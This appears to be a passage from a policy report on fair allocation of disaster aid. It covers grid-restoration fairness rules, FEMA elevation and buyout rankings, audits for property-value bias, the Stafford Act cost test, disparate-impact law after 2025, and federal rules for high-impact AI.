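*Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) compares fairness rules for repairing a damaged grid. It distinguishes two kinds of fairness that resemble the two meanings of equity introduced earlier: treating equal need equally and favoring greater need.

*Horizontal fairness* aims for similar service everywhere. If *y* is the average share of a place's electricity demand that is met over the day, the plan maximizes the sum over all places of

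*y*^(1 − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

When *α* is 1, the formula uses the logarithm of *y* instead. A higher *α* gives more weight to the places with the worst service, and as *α* grows without limit, the rule becomes max-min fairness.

*Vertical fairness* favors vulnerable places. The plan makes the largest value of this product as small as possible:

vulnerability score × hours of unmet demand

An hour at half power counts as half an hour. The plan can also guarantee each place a certain fraction of the service it would get under horizontal fairness.

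Horizontal and vertical fairness can conflict. Suppose two places each need one unit of electricity, only one unit is available, and their vulnerability scores are 2 and 1. Horizontal fairness gives each place half a unit. Vertical fairness gives the more vulnerable place two-thirds of the unit, which makes the two shortfalls equal once each is multiplied by its vulnerability score (2 × 1/3 and 1 × 2/3).

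The researchers tested their rules on the IEEE 33-bus system, a standard model of a local grid with 33 connection points. Six broken lines split it into seven areas, and ten repair workers had 24 hours to reconnect them. The vulnerability scores were random whole numbers from 1 to 5, so the results show how the rules work but can't show which real neighborhoods would benefit.

The cheapest plan left one area without power for 17 hours. The area used little electricity and had no generators of its own, so repairing its line early would have saved less money than other repairs. A plan based on max-min fairness cut the area's blackout to 10 hours.

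| Plan | Increase in cost | Service at the worst-served point |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | – | 7 of 24 hours |
| Horizontal fairness with a cost limit | 8.6% | 10 of 24 hours |
| Max-min fairness, no cost limit | 52.4% | 14 of 24 hours |

Most of the cost in this model is the estimated value of electricity that people needed and didn't get. The max-min plan cost 52 percent more than the cheapest plan, although it delivered only 5.8 percent less electricity in total. The cheapest plan left little demand unmet, so a small drop in delivery raised the cost by a large percentage.

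A higher *α* puts more weight on fairness, but it didn't always raise costs further. Without a cost limit, horizontal fairness raised costs by 54 percent at *α* = 1, 88 percent at *α* = 2 and 75 percent at *α* = 5. Horizontal fairness depends on the percentage of demand met in each place, while cost depends on the amount of electricity, and places differ in how much they use. When Mao and colleagues gave every place the same demand, the loss in total service no longer fell as *α* rose.

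### Why the cost sometimes jumps

A *trade-off curve* shows how much fairness an agency can get at each level of cost. To draw one, researchers solve the problem repeatedly with different cost limits. For vertical fairness without guaranteed service, the results were:

| Highest increase in cost allowed | Actual increase | Worst weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.6% | 65 |
| 40% | 30.4% | 60 |
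| 50% | 49.4% | 45 |
| No limit | 76.4% | 30 |

Between the first two plans, the cost rises by about 25 percentage points and the worst shortfall hardly improves. The next 19 points bring three times as much improvement. An official who looked only at the first two plans might conclude that further fairness was too expensive and miss this larger improvement.

Costs jump like this because some decisions are all-or-nothing. A crew has to finish one line before moving to the next, and an isolated area with no generators gets no power until its line works. Sharing the available electricity more fairly can't help people who aren't connected to it. The only way to help them is to repair their line earlier, which can delay power for much larger areas. Mao and colleagues prove that a pattern like the one in the table requires different all-or-nothing decisions at different cost limits, though these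 decisions could also involve when batteries charge.

Once places are connected, operators can divide electricity among them in almost any proportion. Under horizontal fairness, one plan guaranteed each place 75 percent of its service and another guaranteed 85 percent. The two plans used the same repair schedule and cost almost the same, but divided the power differently. One connection point with the highest vulnerability score kept full power during the evening shortage, while less vulnerable neighbors had more cuts.

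Combining limits can prevent an optimizer from reducing the worst shortfall. The worst weighted shortfall stayed at 70 with the 75 percent guarantee, whether the cost could rise by 25, 40 or 50 percent, but fell as low as 45 without it. The guarantee prevented the optimizer from moving enough service to more vulnerable places.

House elevations are also all-or-nothing, so a small change in a fairness rule could change which houses a town elevates, whereas the town could adjust cash payments by small amounts.

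### When to change the objective

A fairness constraint changes how much each group gets but not how applicants are ranked within the group. Suppose the state reserves 40 of its 100 elevations for a poorer area, where the applicants are 50 families in houses like B, worth $100,000, and 50 in houses worth $95,000 with the same flood risk. At a 3.1 percent discount rate, all of them pass the cost test. If the state still ranks by avoided damage, all 40 elevations go to the $100,000 houses, even if the families in the $95,000 houses are larger, poorer or less able to move.

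The community rules in Gloucester City restricted where most of the benefit could go but still ranked houses by net benefit, so they could miss the most burdened household even when it lived in a priority area. If property value is a poor measure of harm, it distorts comparisons within poor neighborhoods as well as between rich and poor ones, and the agency needs a different objective.

A constraint makes more sense when the objective is reasonable for most decisions but could produce a result nobody should have to accept, such as a 17-hour blackout that a different repair order could shorten. The Netherlands uses a version of this constraint for floods. Its law sets safety standards, which on the coast require protection against a flood with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, according to *Bridging the legitimacy gap*. The standards vary with the type of risk and with cost-benefit analysis,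 so efficiency still affects how much protection people get.

An agency can also make equity the objective instead of a constraint. Andrews and colleagues used the gap between disadvantaged people and everyone else as the objective, and a constraint kept each area's share of vaccines close to its share of the population. For house elevations, FEMA could rank projects by risk burden and still require a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1.0. This would exclude the $20,000 cabin, because elevating it would cost far more than it could save. But at a 7 percent discount rate, if avoided building damage were the only benefit counted, it would also exclude House B before anyone compared its burden with House A's.

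## Setting and testing the objective of an allocation system

Before an agency uses software to rank disaster projects, it should write down which harm it wants to reduce and test how closely the rankings follow property value instead. Federal law gives FEMA considerable discretion to do this, although every mitigation project must be cost-effective and the Constitution limits the use of race.

### Choices to make before ranking anything

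An allocation system's objective should state the harm it is meant to reduce, but agencies often skip this step. *The Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities Mitigation Grant Program*, a RAND study (Clancy, Finucane and colleagues, 2022), found that missing data and a lack of clearly defined goals and metrics made it hard to assess the program's equity. Most of the risk assessment tools it reviewed focused on damage to assets, so an agency that picks a tool before stating the harm will probably end up with property damage as its goal. "Reduce flood losses" is too vague, because it could mean repair bills, deaths or months in a motel. "Keep as many families as possible from losing their home to a flood in the next 30 years" is specific enough to favor some projects over others.

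An allocation system can count buildings, households or areas. A building with four rented apartments counts once if the unit is the building and four times if the unit is the household. An area may be the right unit for deciding where to build a levee, but area averages can hide the households that flood most.

*Choice of measure.* The candidates include income-weighted damage, risk burden, people served and lost well-being. Soden and colleagues complain that disaster experts too often measure what they have data for instead of what matters most. Even when a measure leaves out property value, property value can still affect which projects are chosen through their cost. If a town has $1.3 million for buyouts and wants to buy as many homes as possible, it can afford ten homes like House B at $130,000 each but only three like House A at $430,000. Counting homes removes the bias toward expensive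 houses, but it also gives the town a reason to move poorer families out first.

The designers of an allocation system need to decide whether its score will screen projects or rank them, because a measure can be accurate enough for screening but too rough for ranking. If a benefit-cost ratio could be off by 20 percent either way, a project at 3.0 almost certainly passes a threshold of 1.0, but nobody can tell whether it is better than a project at 2.8.

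The agency should publish the weights before applications arrive, so that officials can't adjust them to suit an applicant they know about. It should also publish the code and, if it uses a language model, the prompt.

An accountable authority, such as a council, legislature or agency head, should choose the harm and the weights, and programmers should carry out that choice. At present, a program administrator's personal sense of what is equitable and effective is usually the main factor in who takes part in buyouts, according to *A Decision Framework for Equitable Use of Federal Funds* (2025), a guide from researchers at Stony Brook University.

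The guide offers towns a more systematic method, based partly on interviews with ten officials and other experts. A town first works out how many buildings it could buy, given past and expected damage and the available money. It then estimates how much to offer owners, and finally considers how buyouts would affect owners, renters and different kinds of households. The guide's questions are sensible, but the order is risky because the town has already used damage and budgets to draw up its list before it considers the people affected.

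An agency also can't easily hand the judgment to a model trained on public opinion. Han and colleagues found that when judging whether a share was fair, language models agreed with individual people in only 55 to 67 percent of cases, and stronger reasoning models did no better. When they trained two models further on human answers, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer. This hides the disagreement that a public body is supposed to settle.

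### Giving every building the same value

The most direct test of dependence on property value is to give every building the same value, leave everything else alone and compare the new ranking with the old one. These are the elevation ratios for the two houses at a 7 percent discount rate:

| Building value used | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual ($400,000 and $100,000) | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| $250,000 for both | 1.72 | 1.72 |

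The ratios become equal, so House A's entire lead came from the value of the building. Any common value would make the two houses tie, but the choice of $250,000 does affect whether they pass the cost test. The auditor should therefore use the common value only to compare projects, not to decide eligibility.

A ranking fails if many funded projects drop off the list. Failing doesn't prove the ranking is unfair, because protecting expensive buildings can serve the goal of a program meant to reduce insurance claims. But officials running a program meant to protect families would have to explain the result.

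Buyouts need two versions of the test because the building's value is also part of the cost. If the auditor equalizes only the benefits, House A's ratio falls from 0.66 to 0.41 and House B's rises from 0.55 to 1.37. If the auditor equalizes the purchase prices too, both houses have a ratio of 0.64. An auditor who reports only one version could make the formula look strongly biased or not biased at all, depending on the version.

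A trained model can pass the simple test even if its rankings depend on property value. If the model never received a building's value, changing that value will not change the ranking, but the model may have learned to infer the value from floor area, roof and neighborhood. The auditor should retrain the model with damage recorded as a share of each building's value and see which projects change rank, much as Obermeyer and colleagues replaced medical costs with chronic conditions in the hospital data.

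### Reporting who gets the money and the protection

An agency should also report its results by income, tenure and race, and it should count both the money spent and the harm avoided. Suppose the state elevates 50 houses like A and 50 like B, at $90,000 each:

| What the report counts | Share going to B houses |
|---|---|
| Grant money | 50% |
| Families protected | 50% |
| Avoided damage, in dollars | 20% |
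| Avoided damage, relative to local income | 50% |

An agency that published only the dollar value of avoided damage would seem to neglect poorer families even if it treated them the same as richer ones. Conversely, equal spending would hide unequal protection if the state spent half its money on deep floods in the richer area and half on shallow floods in the poorer area.

Results broken down by tenure should describe the building's occupants. If the state elevates a rented house, the landlord owns the improvement and the tenant is better protected from flooding, so the report should record both benefits.

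The comparison group should be households with similar flood risk, including those that didn't apply. The program fails the test if a group's share of the protection is well below its share of those households and differences in flood risk don't explain the gap. Reporting the shares at each stage, as Plough and colleagues did in North Carolina, would also show whether the group's share fell before the application stage, at the cost test or in the ranking.

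### Changing the weights and the discount rate

Officials can reasonably disagree about the discount rate and about how much more a dollar matters to a poorer family. An auditor can rerun the ranking across the plausible range and record how often each project passes and how often it comes first. With two discount rates, three elasticities and no minimum weight, the elevation ratios are:

| Discount rate | Elasticity | House A | House B |
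|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 7% | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 7% | 1.4 | 0.96 | 1.67 |
| 3.1% | 0 | 4.30 | 1.07 |
| 3.1% | 1 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 3.1% | 1.4 | 1.49 | 2.60 |

Each house passes in five of the six runs, so there is a good case for letting both compete. Their ranking is much less secure because it reverses when the elasticity rises above 1, although the discount rate doesn't affect it.

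A ranking fails this test if a small change in a disputed number replaces most of the winners. With 100 applications from each type of house and money for 100 elevations, changing the elasticity from 0.9 to 1.1 would move every grant from the A houses to the B houses. Nobody can measure the elasticity that precisely. If a ranking fails, the agency should either have its governing body choose the number openly or stop using the score to rank.

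### Checking places with few past claims

A model trained on insurance claims may be least accurate where few people have insurance. Suppose a storm floods 100 identical houses in each of two neighborhoods, and 60 owners have insurance in the first but only 10 in the second. If the average claim is $30,000, claims total $1.8 million in the first neighborhood and $300,000 in the second. A model trained on those totals would estimate that the second suffered a sixth as much damage.

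Checking the model against the claims would reveal no error, because it learned to predict them. The auditor needs an independent measure, such as high-water marks, door-to-door inspections or aerial images. The auditor then groups places by their number of past claims and compares predicted with observed damage in each group. A model fails if it consistently predicts too little damage where claims are scarce, even if it is accurate on average. Insured owners tend to be richer, so this error would mostly hurt poorer places.

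Soden and colleagues warned in 2019 that disaster planning already neglected places with poor or missing data, often because those places lacked resources. They also criticized systems that don't show the uncertainty in their results. If only a few low-claim places have good observations, the auditor should report a wide margin of error instead of a pass.

### Comparing with a simple rule or a lottery

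A complicated ranking should do better than a simple one at reducing the harm the agency has named. To test this, the auditor can compare the software's ranking with a thousand simulated lotteries among the eligible projects and with a plain rule such as "most frequent flooding first."

Suppose 100 families apply to have their homes elevated, and a program can elevate 50. Half the homes have a 20 percent chance of flooding each year, and half have a 2 percent chance. On average, a lottery would prevent 5.5 floods a year, while a simple rule that elevates the homes most likely to flood would prevent 10. Software that also prevented 10 would cost more and be harder to explain, with no added benefit.

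Whether an optimizer beats a lottery depends on the measure. In the earlier example with 100 houses of each type, the optimizer avoided more damage than the lottery but did not protect more families. Software fails the comparison if it does better only in property dollars.

Families can understand simple rules and lotteries, and a lottery gives equal chances to applicants whom the agency has no sound basis for ranking. A lottery would also produce better evidence. Studies of buyouts struggle to separate the program's effect from differences between participants and nonparticipants, but if chance decides who gets a grant, researchers can compare winners with losers.

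A lottery is a bad way to choose between a house that floods every few years and one that may never flood. The agency could rank houses by flood risk first and draw lots only among those with close scores, or give families at greater risk more tickets. A lottery also can't correct for an unfair eligibility test, because a house that fails the test never enters the draw.

### What the cost-effectiveness requirement allows

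The cost test applies even to the family with the highest risk burden, but the Stafford Act doesn't require FEMA to use dollars to rank the projects that pass. FEMA could therefore rank them by risk burden or people protected, or choose among them by lottery, without a new law.

FEMA also has some choice about how projects qualify. It already accepts standard benefits that are the same for cheap and expensive houses. GAO describes another exception, the 5 Percent Initiative, which under certain conditions lets states use up to 5 percent of a Hazard Mitigation Grant Program award for projects that applicants justify in writing. In June 2026, GAO also listed written justification as an option for projects under $1 million, but it cited a FEMA guide from January 2025, before the discount rate went back up.

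A bolder change, such as replacing dollars in the cost test itself, is legally less certain than it was in 2023, when Miller and colleagues found that FEMA could adopt another reasonable method. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to the agency. FEMA still has a good argument, because the mitigation clause lets the president judge cost-effectiveness. The White House budget office is the more immediate obstacle, since FEMA follows its guidance on benefit-cost analysis.

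### Disparate impact after the 2025 order

A rule has a *disparate impact* if it looks neutral but hurts one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. A property-value formula that sends less aid to Black neighborhoods could fit this description. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. The Justice Department removed it that December from its rules under Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs, in DOJ's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025). Other departments have followed:

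| Law | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Title VI, FEMA grants | Only intentional discrimination violates the rules since June |
| Title VI, HUD grants | HUD proposed the same change in August |
| Fair Housing Act | HUD proposed in January to drop its disparate-impact rule, but courts still recognize these claims |
| Stafford Act | The ban on discrimination by race or economic status remains, but FEMA hasn't settled whether it covers unintended effects |

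FEMA's parent department, Homeland Security, made the change for FEMA through a rule it issued without asking for public comment (DHS, 2026). The rule took effect on 22 June. FEMA awarded about $43 billion in grants in fiscal year 2024, including $2.4 billion for hazard mitigation. *Trump ends a civil rights policy for disaster aid* (Frank, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates had used the deleted regulations to press governments to consider minority communities when they rebuild.

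Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, private citizens have been unable to enforce Title VI against unintended discriminatory effects. The government still could, but it can no longer do so for FEMA grants.

The outcome at HUD was still undecided in August. In January, HUD (2026) argued that courts, not the department, should decide how disparate impact works under the Fair Housing Act. HUD's supplemental notice in August (2026) would also remove disparate impact from the department's Title VI rules. That would rule out future findings like the one against Texas in 2022, which rested on the effects of the state's scoring rules. *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that liability under the Fair Housing Act survives because of court precedent. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in 2015. The Act covers housing sales, rentals,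 financing and related activities, so it may apply more easily to a home repair program than to a drainage grant.

State law may go further. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). States are also suing HUD over funding conditions for state and local fair housing agencies. They allege that HUD's guidance prevents those agencies from pursuing disparate-impact claims even where state law allows them, according to National Law Review.

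The Stafford Act may offer the closest fit to the complaint about property values, because it prohibits discrimination based on economic status. Sugar Law Center's *FEMA flood program could violate civil rights law* traces the provision to discrimination in aid after Hurricane Camille and quotes the center's director, who calls this protection unusual for an antidiscrimination clause. DHS left the corresponding regulation unchanged but noted that the clause doesn't expressly mention unintended effects and that FEMA may interpret it further. A richer applicant could also use the clause to argue that income weights discriminate by economic status. That argument seems weak for mitigation grants, since Congress gives small, impoverished communities a larger federal share.

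### Measuring race without scoring by it

The government can use race to distribute benefits only if it has a compelling reason and tailors the policy narrowly, and few policies meet this standard. Some rules in the research literature would probably fail it if a public agency adopted them. For example, one version of the optimizer in the Texas power grid study minimized outages for the worst-off racial or ethnic group.

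DHS argues that even liability for disparate impact pushes grant recipients toward racial balancing, because they have to look for gaps and then close them. This is the department's reasoning, not a court ruling on disaster aid. The same rule leaves room for audits, since DHS still expects grant recipients to have data on how many members of minority groups benefit and accepts that such data can help prove intentional discrimination.

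An agency can measure racial gaps, and it can replace property value with flood depth, income or household size for reasons unrelated to race. Adjusting scores by race carries a much greater legal risk, and choosing a race-neutral measure mainly to change the racial mix of recipients carries some risk. Some agencies may prefer not to audit for racial gaps because the results could become evidence against them, although knowing about a gap doesn't by itself prove that an agency intended it.

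### Federal rules for high-impact AI

An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. Under the memo, a system is *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's access to housing or government services. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

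A model that ranked families for FEMA grants would probably count as high-impact under the memo. FEMA's damage-mapping system might not, if it only informs decisions that people make on other grounds. The memo probably doesn't cover the BCA Toolkit at all, because the toolkit follows a formula that people wrote. It also wouldn't cover a state that used an optimizer to decide which applications to forward, since it governs only federal agencies. The memo therefore leaves out some of the decisions that property value is most likely to affect. Where it does apply, it doesn't specify what agencies should maximize, so a system could meet every requirement and still rank House A first because it is worth more.

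### Three objections

Letting officials choose the objective invites politics, but a dollar formula also reflects political choices, including which benefits to count and which discount rate to use. Announcing the objective in advance and recording every override limits favoritism toward particular applicants. These steps won't stop a legislature from choosing a bad objective, but they make the choice easier to challenge. In Texas, for example, HUD could estimate the effect of two scoring rules because the state had written them down.

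Every added term also gives applicants another number to inflate. If a score multiplies flood risk by the number of residents, a family of four that claims a fifth member raises its score by 25 percent. The existing formula has the same weakness, since an applicant who documents a higher building cost gets a larger benefit. Agencies can reduce the problem by using few terms, checking a random sample of claims, and relying on facts that someone other than the applicant records, such as water levels. Drawing lots among eligible projects also helps, because an applicant whose project already qualifies gains nothing by exaggerating.

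A better objective can't help places that never apply, and a town without staff or matching money needs those first. But an agency can rank more than its applicants. It could score every flood-prone home using maps and public records, then compare the 100 with the greatest need against its applications. If the applications included only four of those homes, roughly the rate in North Carolina, the agency could contact the owners of the other 96.
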